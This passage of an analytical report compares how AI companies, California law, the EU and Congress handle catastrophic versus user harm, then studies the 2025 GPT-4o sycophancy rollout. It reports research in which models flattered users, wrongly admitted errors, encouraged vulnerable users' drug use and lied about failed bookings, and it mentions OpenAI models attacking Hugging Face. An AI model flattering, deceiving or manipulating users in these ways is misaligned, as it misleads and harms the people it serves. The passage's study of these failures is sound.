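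A better test compares people who deal with the same kind of harm. Among those who work on user harm, the researchers who shape the model can earn almost twice as much as the analysts who investigate cases. The purity thesis predicts this gap, but so does the fierce competition for machine-learning researchers. The user-safety planner's salary is harder to reconcile with the thesis, because the planner handles practical operations yet earns $20,000 more than the threat modeller, whose work is among the most abstract in AI safety.

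Eight advertisements from one company are a small sample, and they differ in date and seniority. The advertised pay excludes shares, which can be worth more than the salary. None of the advertisements is for the people who read the most distressing conversations, whose pay would be the most informative.

OpenAI's departmental structure fits the purity thesis better. Preparedness, model policy and research on social effects belong to Safety Systems, while the job planning user-safety operations was in Go To Market, the department that also covers sales. *User Safety & Risk Operations Analyst, Global Response*, an ad for a job in Dublin, places trust and safety operations within the Support organisation, though *Senior Operations Analyst, User Safety & Risk Operations* lists a Trust & Safety department. The main boundary thus seems to lie between staff who shape the model and staff who deal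 with its users. Some research on user harm is on the model side, which has more prestige.

In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish results for every tracked risk category at each major launch, along with the reasoning behind its decision to release. The framework contains no such promise about tests on self-harm and emotional reliance, though these do appear in the company's safety reports.

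The gap is widest in authority over releases. OpenAI's own rules bar the release of a model that reaches the "high" threshold for biological weapons until its safeguards are good enough. No published rule sets a similar condition for emotional reliance. The governance framework also names the people who may propose changes to it, including the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the security and compliance chiefs and the general counsel. Nobody is on that list specifically to represent users' wellbeing, and none of the named posts is clinical. This pattern fits the purity thesis, but the size of a catastrophe could also explain it. A fairer test would compare two harms of similar size, one abstract and one messy, but the frameworks don't include such a pair.

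The evidence is poorest on headcount because the companies do not publish how many people work on each kind of harm. The few known figures, such as the seven people on mission alignment, come mostly from reports of teams closing. Those closures suggest that abstract work is less secure than its prestige implies. OpenAI's Superalignment team had the most abstract problem in the company, two famous leaders and the promise of a large amount of computing power, but it lasted only ten months. OpenAI could not run ChatGPT for long without people to deal with fraud and abuse, but it can run it without a team studying superintelligence.

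## How laws and public bodies divide AI safety

An AI company's executives can reassign safety staff or drop a risk from the company's safety framework at any time. A statute that defines a harm, sets duties and names an official to enforce them is harder to change, so it gives the staff who work on that harm a more secure position.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on catastrophic risk from AI on 29 September 2025 and a law on companion chatbots two weeks later. One company may have to obey both for the same model, but neither law mentions the other.

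### Two California laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, applies to anyone who offers Californians a companion chatbot, which it defines as a system that gives humanlike replies, can meet "a user's social needs" and can keep up a relationship over several conversations.

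| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those with yearly revenue above $500 million | Operators of companion chatbots, whatever their size |
| What counts as harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Content about suicide or self-harm; mistaking the chatbot for a human; for known minors, also sexual content and long sessions without a break |
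| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | Keep and publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm; tell users they are talking to AI |
| What companies report | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from using models internally | From July 2027, the yearly number of referrals to crisis services, and the protocols |
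| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office of Suicide Prevention |
| What the public sees | A yearly anonymised summary of incidents | The reported data, posted online |
| Who may sue | Only the Attorney General, for up to $1 million per violation | Anyone injured by a violation, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

The number of victims is only part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

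- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Much of this came from the companies. The legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and made the practice compulsory because some reported too little. SB 53 has since influenced the companies too. The "single incident" limit in OpenAI's 2026 governance framework matches the law's wording.

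SB 53 may also discourage companies from covering user harm in their frameworks. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty, but the law defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risk. A promise about emotional reliance in the same document would have uncertain legal force, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise leaving it out.

The law lets staff sue over retaliation for warning the authorities about a catastrophic risk, but only if they are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That includes a weapons evaluator but probably not a psychologist who studies distressed users. The psychologist would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking. It may not cover a report that a chatbot encourages delusions if no law forbids this.

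SB 243 creates work for user-harm staff, but the reports it requires will be hard to interpret. If a company's crisis referrals fall from one year to the next, its users may be in less distress, or its detector may be missing more cases. The law limits the reports to the referral count and the protocols, so they will not show how many people used the chatbot.

SB 243, the law on smaller harms, could still cost a company more in court than SB 53. If 5,000 users each proved an injury from one violation, the minimum damages would be $5 million, five times the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. The law firm ZwillGen points out that they would not have to prove financial loss.

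### One delusion, two laws

Suppose a man uses a general-purpose chatbot for his accounts and for company. Over a month it agrees with his growing belief that strangers are sending him coded messages. He stops sleeping, quits his job and ends up in hospital with psychosis. He is an adult, and he never mentions suicide.

If the model is above the computing threshold, SB 53 covers its developer but not this harm, because the harm affects one patient and the law's threshold is more than 50 people. Harm to 51 patients in separate cases would probably not count as a single incident. Agreeing with a delusion is also not help with a weapon or any of the listed crimes. Encouraging suicide is a crime in California, but it isn't on the list.

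A lawyer might instead argue that the chatbot's behavior was a "loss of control" of a frontier model, which developers must report if it causes a death or bodily injury, even to one person. SB 53 does not define the term. Some alignment researchers would say that a chatbot that feeds delusions against its developer's wishes is a small example of it. A court is more likely to apply the term to a model that escapes or resists shutdown, and this chatbot was running normally on the company's servers. Even if the argument worked, the man could not sue under SB 53 himself.

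SB 243 lets victims sue, but it may not cover this chatbot. The law exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, and this man's chatbot also kept him company. An analysis for the California Legislature contrasted general models such as ChatGPT with products marketed as companions, such as Replika. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims thinks the law could cover some chatbots that are not purely social. The law defines the chatbots it covers by what they can do, so the firm's reading seems better, at least for a chatbot that remembers its users.

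Even then, none of the duties would have helped him much. The company must tell him the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would be fooled, and he may already know it is a machine. The reminders every three hours to take a break are only for users the company knows are minors. The suicide protocol would require the company to refer him to a crisis service if he talked about suicide or self-harm, but by then the delusion would already have caused most of the damage.

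That leaves him with the ordinary law of negligence and defective products, which families are already using to sue chatbot companies. SB 243 preserves those claims. However, a lawsuit after the event does not require any team to test for delusions before release.

### What the public institutes chose to study

Governments also divide the work when they decide what their own experts should study. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and its founding plans covered psychological effects, manipulation and biased outputs as well as weapons and loss of control. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

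Fraud and child abuse harm individuals, so the new scope was wider than catastrophic risk. But most of it concerned what criminals might do with AI, much like Mądry's category of "bad people" at OpenAI, and that doesn't cover a chatbot that deepens a user's delusion. The institute's researchers still did some work on such subjects. Their report on trends in frontier AI that December included a survey in which a third of British respondents had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year. The new name is therefore weak evidence of what the institute's staff work on. Whatever its scope, the institute cannot fine a company or block a release.

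In the United States, the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. CAISI would focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

The public debate was about bias and free speech, with little discussion of users' mental health. Neither government announced that it was abandoning distressed users.

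Companies also had an interest in the American body's scope. Before the change of name, OpenAI proposed that companies be exempt from state rules on "frontier model security" if they let the institute review their models, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A year later, OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda with separate headings for frontier safety and youth safety. Under frontier safety, OpenAI wants CAISI to test the most capable models and federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Under youth safety, it supports age checks, parental controls, crisis protocols and independent audits. The agenda contains no comparable proposal for adults in distress, although most ChatGPT users are adults.

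Federal oversight of companion chatbots has fallen mainly to a different agency, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. As in California, separate public bodies handle weapons risks and the risks these chatbots pose to teenagers. Faegre Drinker's *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025) describes the commission's demand that large technology companies explain how they keep the chatbots safe, particularly for minors.

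### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering both kinds of harm. It places extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models because of "systemic risk", which includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A risk can be systemic because of a model's reach, and the harm need not come from a single incident, so in principle many separate injuries can count.

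A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can meet these duties. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The code describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It mentions influence through long conversations, which is how a chatbot deepens a delusion, but a chatbot that merely flatters its user does not fit the description because it has no strategy and no target population.

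Early drafts also listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks. In the final code, it and public mental health are two of many examples that companies should consider when they look for further systemic risks. A company could therefore decide that delusions among its users are a systemic risk, test for them and set a limit. It could also decide that they are not, and the regulator would check that judgement afterwards.

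The duty to report incidents is firmer. Under the code, one person's death or serious harm to one person's mental health counts as a serious incident if the model was involved. The case of the man with psychosis might qualify, though the company would have to connect his illness to its model.

The Act also bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit people's age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban on manipulation covers unintended effects as well as deliberate ones, but it requires a manipulative or deceptive technique. It is an open question whether habitual flattery counts as one.

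Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, restrict it or withdraw it from the market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When one company makes both the model and the chatbot, the Commission's AI Office can supervise both. One EU regulator could therefore treat a weapons risk and widespread delusions among users as failures of the same product. These powers are only four months old, and the Commission will probably give most of its attention to the four compulsory risks.

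### Bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law comparable to either Californian one, but members of Congress have proposed many. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on frontier AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

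Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three proposals and contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one with a Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues mention no duty concerning a chatbot's effect on its user in any of the three.

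Other bills address chatbots' harm to users, but almost always only for children. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026) announced the SAFE KIDS Act, which would require design guardrails and parental settings in response to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes a bill that would stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic conversations with children. In August a Senate committee approved four child-safety proposals covering addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* described an expected clash with the House, which had passed a package that several senators called "toothless".

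Schiff wrote both a frontier bill and a chatbot bill, so the separation can exist without two camps of politicians with different concerns. Trahan also wrote two bills. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes her CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A politician who cares about both kinds of harm still has to deal with different committees, agencies and lobbyists for each.

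Liability law could bring the two kinds of work together, because a court can award damages for one injury or for thousands. But the CLAIM Act and the SAFE AI Act both emphasise harm to third parties, a term that doesn't ordinarily include the person talking to the chatbot. A 2025 Senate bill seems better suited to user harm, because it would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers.

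A Senate draft reported in September 2026 would combine a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care usually extends to a product's users, so the law could cover both user harm and catastrophic risk, depending on how the final text defines the duty. The draft would also override state AI laws, so a narrow federal duty could leave Californians with less protection than they have now.

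The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any of these bills that has not passed by then will have to start again.

### One law or two?

The best argument for separate laws is that they need to cover different companies. A small firm running a companion chatbot on a modest model can seriously harm a teenager. That firm would fall below SB 53's thresholds for computing and revenue, and lowering the thresholds enough to cover it would burden thousands of developers with paperwork about bioweapons.

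The remedies differ for good reasons too. A family can sue over a suicide because there is an identifiable victim and a record of the conversation. After an engineered pandemic, the company responsible could pay for only a fraction of the damage, so regulators have to act beforehand, based on tests. Referral counts are safe to publish, but some of those test results must stay secret because a detailed report on how a model helped with a pathogen would help an attacker.

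Some advocates for people harmed by AI today also oppose a merger. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) objected when American officials grouped threats to humanity and harms to individuals together under "safety". He compared this with the Truman administration's response to white mobs that attacked Black Americans. The administration promised a "right to safety" from lawless violence, and reformers then focused on better police procedures, which left the violence of the police and prisons largely unchallenged. Chen feared that AI critics who wanted to challenge surveillance and workers' loss of power would similarly end up managing audits and standards. His warning is reasonable for broad critiques of the industry, but it applies less to a man with psychosis who would have benefited from a routine test.

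One argument against separate laws is that they leave out people like him. California passed two laws within a fortnight, and neither covered him. A third law for delusions would help, but legislators would then need a fourth for the next kind of harm chatbots cause. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) reports that state legislators have already introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety and warns of a confusing patchwork.

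Separate laws also treat injuries to users as isolated events, even though one faulty update can reach hundreds of millions of people in a day. Drug regulators face a similar problem, but the same agency considers both common side effects that make patients miserable and rare ones that kill them, and manufacturers report both. The comparison is imperfect because an AI system, unlike a drug, could plan a cyberattack, but drug regulation shows that one regulator can use several kinds of evidence and set different rules for different harms.

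On balance, it makes sense to keep duties and remedies separate but to combine reporting. California could keep both laws and require companies to report serious mental harm to users alongside critical safety incidents, so that one office saw both kinds of report on a model. The annual review in SB 53 is unlikely to lead to this. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will advise on which models and developers should count as "frontier", but SB 53 does not require it to reconsider which harms count.

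## Why sycophancy reached users although researchers knew of it

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it within days. Alignment researchers had been writing about sycophancy since 2021 and testing for it since 2022, but no law required OpenAI to test for it, and the company had no test for it.

### From a warning to a measurement

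Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, described "sycophant" models in a 2021 essay, *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*. She asked readers to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The candidates include Saints, who want what is best for the child, Sycophants, who do whatever pleases the child in the short term, and Schemers, who have plans of their own. The child can only watch how candidates behave in a trial, where all three kinds can behave well. Cotra argued that people who train AI are in much the same position, since they mostly judge a model by its outward behaviour.

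Her examples were about powerful future systems. A model that gives financial advice might put customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent. A biotechnology model might secretly release pathogens so it could quickly supply the cure. If people noticed later and penalised the behaviour, the model might become honest or get better at hiding what it did. A chatbot that calls a bad business plan brilliant is a small, early case of the same failure, but it wasn't what worried her.

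In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested models for sycophancy using artificial set-ups. A simulated user introduced himself as someone with a certain view on politics, philosophy or language technology, then asked a multiple-choice question, and the models tended to pick the answer he would like. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tried more realistic tasks on five assistants that companies had already released: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. When Claude 1.3 answered correctly and was then told "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it or to have written it.

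Sharma and colleagues suspected that training contributed to sycophancy. Developers commonly ask people to choose between two replies, train a second program, called a preference model, to predict their choices, and then train the assistant to write replies that the preference model scores highly. The researchers had GPT-4 label the replies in 15,000 such comparisons for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature raised the chance that a person preferred a reply. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also raised the chance, though no single feature changed it by more than about six percentage points.

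They also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a short, unexplained correction 95% of the time. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers had picked each agreeing reply as the best of 4,096 attempts and compared it with such a bare correction. When the correction explained the error, the model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the agreeing reply 45% of the time. Some sycophancy was also present before training against the preference model began, so human preferences can't be the whole cause.

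Newer evidence suggests that people's preference for agreement is fairly weak and varies with the setting. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance. In a sample from the dataset Sharma and colleagues had used, people preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. In a dataset from paid annotators in five countries, the gap was only 1.5 points. Much of the preference was for agreeing with true claims.

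The results were worse on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on replies to their own questions. When users made invalid claims about morals or other people, the gap in favour of the more agreeable reply was 23.4 points there, but slightly negative among the annotators in five countries. Chatbot Arena's voters are the group most like ChatGPT users who press the thumbs-up button.

### How ratings can teach a model to flatter

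OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. How the model behaves depends on how much weight each signal has. The toy example below uses only two signals and invented numbers. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
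|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| One third | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

If *w* is the weight on user ratings, the honest answer's total score is 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*, or 0.8 − 0.3*w*. The flattering answer's is 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*, or 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The two are equal when *w* is one third, and the flattering answer scores higher when *w* is above that. Training makes the model more likely to write whichever answer scores higher, so raising the weight from 30% to 40% would make training favour flattery instead of honesty, although neither signal had changed. If users preferred flattery less strongly, there would still be a threshold, but it would be higher. For example, if they rated the flattering answer 0.6 instead of 0.9, it would score higher only when *w* was above two thirds.

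Averages can also hide the problem. Suppose 98 out of 100 users dislike flattery and the other two love it. Honest answers will score better on average than flattering ones, but a model that can tell the two groups apart will score highest by flattering only the users who love it.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported this result five months before OpenAI's update. The researchers took a small version of Llama 3 that already had safety training, had language models play users who gave thumbs up or down, and retrained the chatbot on those ratings over several rounds. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage them to give in. When only 2% did, it learned to encourage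 those users and still gave the rest suitable advice. The descriptions of users given to the model hinted at who was gullible, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed those hints.

Williams and colleagues tried two fixes, with limited success. Adding standard safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harmful replies. Having another AI filter out bad conversations worked better but could backfire. With the filter in place, a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings began talking customers out of booking at all. On the sycophancy tests that Sharma's team had published, the manipulative models often scored no worse than they had before training.

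No real people took part in these experiments, and the researchers chose the 2% figure rather than estimating how many people are vulnerable. But they explained that companies would want to train on users' ratings because the data is free and satisfied users are good for business.

Removing user ratings would not remove the pressure towards sycophancy either, because developers also use AI judges that grade replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a separate copy of a small model on each of 20 such sets of criteria, and on each of 20 sets that favoured the opposite values. The copies trained on the first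 20 sets agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others. The difference is small, and the team had picked values that were likely to produce one, but it was in the same direction in all 20 pairs.

### The April 2025 update

By early 2025, an important measure of ChatGPT's success was how many people came back each day or week. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI chose that April's update. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tested them on a small share of users. Users preferred the replies of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

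OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that in training this update, the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The software developer Simon Willison, commenting on this account in a post of the same title, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

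OpenAI's explanation is close to the toy example, though the company published no weights. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler cause. They report that the teams that examined HH found they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. OpenAI more cautiously called its view an early assessment and said that each of the changes may have contributed.

Before the launch, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talked to HH at length, a step that staff call a "vibe check". The team had spent years turning ChatGPT from a cautious, robotic assistant into a warm, empathetic one. But its members thought that HH did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

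The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. These accounts could both be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, and OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". In both accounts, the company knew that some of its specialists had doubts, and it launched HH because trial users liked it.

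The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked it, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it said the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

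That previous version, GG, dated from late March. Altman had just complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. GPT-4o stayed the default until August, and some users came to serious harm in the meantime.

### Which tests could stop the launch

OpenAI's account is unusually specific about its review process. It describes several kinds of check, which had very different effects on the decision.

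| Check | What it looked for | Role in a launch | Outcome for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users; also answers on suicide and health | Could block | Among the best candidates |
| Frontier-risk tests | Help with cyberattacks or bioweapons | Could block, for the most capable models | None reported |
| Routine performance tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | A stand-in for how useful the model is | Generally good |
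| Conversations with expert testers | Whether replies feel helpful and respectful | Advice | Some thought it felt slightly off |
| Trial with some users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Decisive in this case | Users liked it |

The tests that could block a release were mostly about "direct harms performed by a malicious user". Neither these tests nor Mądry's division of the safety teams had an obvious place for harm to users from flattery. OpenAI also had tests for models that invent facts or deceive people, but mainly used them to track progress. It had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model copies the user's attitudes, but that research was not yet part of the launch process. The Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy, but OpenAI had no routine way to check whether a new model followed it.

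Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, criticised this gap in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025). His team had built tests of whether ChatGPT could persuade people to vote a certain way or trick them into accepting insecure code, so OpenAI had people who knew how to measure a model's influence on its users. But it had removed persuasion from its framework only days before the update. Adler thought that OpenAI "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy". He also asked what such tests would have shown, and whether preventing this sort of misbehaviour might be much harder than anyone is ready for.

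His doubt is reasonable because Williams and colleagues' models passed the standard tests. But those models had learned to target a few people, while HH flattered so indiscriminately that ordinary users noticed within hours, so even a crude test would probably have caught it. A model that flatters only the most suggestible 2% of users could pass the same test and do more damage.

### A missing test or commercial pressure?

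Anthropic had a sycophancy test in 2022, which suggests that the way OpenAI organised its work was at fault. OpenAI could have used the test that Sharma and colleagues published in 2023, along with results for GPT-4. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had begun work on its own test, but apparently nobody had to finish it before the next launch. OpenAI's Model Behavior team had what Abbott would call an advisory settlement, meaning that it could give advice but did not control the decision.

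The comparison with Anthropic is weaker evidence than it seems. A company can test a model and release it whatever the result, and Claude 1.3, which gave in on 98% of questions, was Anthropic's own model. Anthropic also had no public chatbot in 2022, so its researchers could study flattery without threatening a popular product. Their interest came from alignment. Sharma and colleagues concluded that developers needed better methods than asking non-experts to rate replies, but they did not measure how flattery affected users.

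The case for commercial pressure rests on how OpenAI made the decision. It had figures showing that people liked HH and came back to it, and the opposing evidence was the impressions of a few testers. Two later experiments suggest that flattery will often raise such figures. Lee's Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026) describes a study by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. People got more enjoyment from the chatbot that agreed with them and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to a chatbot that challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. The third chatbot, a popular model with no special instructions, had effects close to those of the agreeable one.

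The other experiment measured harm to people outside the conversation. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) summarises the study, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science*. In the experiment, which had 2,405 participants, people who had one conversation with a sycophantic AI were more certain that they were right in a dispute and less willing to apologise. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and wanted to use it again, so a company that measures only satisfaction and return visits would record this as a success.

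This didn't require anyone at OpenAI to want the model to flatter users. A thumbs-up usually means that an answer was good, so staff could sincerely read high ratings as evidence of a better model. Commercial pressure also can't fully explain the shortage of papers on sycophancy that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found, because universities don't sell chatbots.

The missing test better explains HH's release. OpenAI withdrew HH within days of seeing how it behaved, which suggests that a clear test result before launch might have stopped it. Competing product goals better explain GG's return, because OpenAI knew by then that GG was also too sycophantic and accepted this to keep the gains in maths and coding. Speed probably mattered too, since GG was the version OpenAI could restore most quickly, but that reason grew weaker as the months passed.

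The occupational theory adds to both explanations that a weapons evaluator at OpenAI could point to a threshold and a rule for what happened when a model crossed it. Executives can still override a threshold, but they have to do it knowingly. The Model Behavior team had only its judgement to set against the product team's numbers.

### What OpenAI changed, and whether it lasted

OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account, it later promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing so based on testers' impressions, even when trial users liked the model. If OpenAI keeps that promise, it will move some authority from the people who measure usage to the people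 who judge behaviour, the kind of change Abbott's theory predicts after a disaster. But OpenAI did not say who would approve a model's behaviour or what score would count as failing.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the new default model, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These large improvements came within four months and show that OpenAI could reduce sycophancy once it was measuring it.

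Commercial pressure quickly returned. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". Offering a choice is better than making everyone use a flattering default, though the people most at risk from constant validation may be the most likely to choose a flattering personality.

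OpenAI has also found a safer use for users' reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how the company uses AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then determine whether ChatGPT did something wrong. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec. OpenAI does not train the model to improve users' moods, so it avoids the mistake it made with the thumbs-up signal. But the method will miss many sycophantic conversations, because flattery tends to make people feel better.

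By September 2026 OpenAI had alignment tests that could block a model, but it introduced them because of concerns about hacking rather than sycophancy. After its models attacked Hugging Face and it realised that GPT-6 Astra might be an exceptionally capable hacker, it required the model to pass the tests before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. The model's system card also includes tests of emotional reliance for users under 18, and presents the results as an improvement on the previous model.

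Personalisation may be making the problem harder to control. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised more personalisation so that users could control how ChatGPT behaves. Letting users set the tone is different from storing a profile of them, but chatbots increasingly do both. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message from that user that invited undue agreement. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of seven percentage points. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. Giving the models someone else's profile instead made little difference.

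Without any profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The messages were designed to provoke sycophancy, so these are not rates for ordinary use, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. Still, such a wide range suggests that developers have a lot of control over how much their models flatter people.

Willison (2026) quotes figures Anthropic published on how often Claude was sycophantic in real conversations where people asked for personal guidance. The rate was 9% overall, 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

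## Emotional dependence and harm from companion chatbots

A flattering chatbot is probably most dangerous for people who talk to it every day and have few other people to ask. OpenAI employees were arguing about these users in 2020, two years before the company launched ChatGPT.

### The Replika dispute

In 2020 OpenAI began letting outside developers build products on its language model GPT-3. One customer was Replika, an app for creating an AI friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that many users fell in love with their Replikas and that sexual conversations were common. When the app started charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote in online forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings.

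Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and some colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for "adult content".

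The ban covered the part of the problem that was easiest to write a rule about, because a reviewer can recognize an erotic message but cannot tell from any single message whether someone has come to depend on the chatbot. Krueger's objection was broader. She told the Times in 2025 that training chatbots to keep people coming back had carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She had left OpenAI by then, but her tests date from the original dispute, so her claim was more than hindsight. The tests covered eating disorders and suicide, though, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that anyone at OpenAI was warning about delusions at the time.

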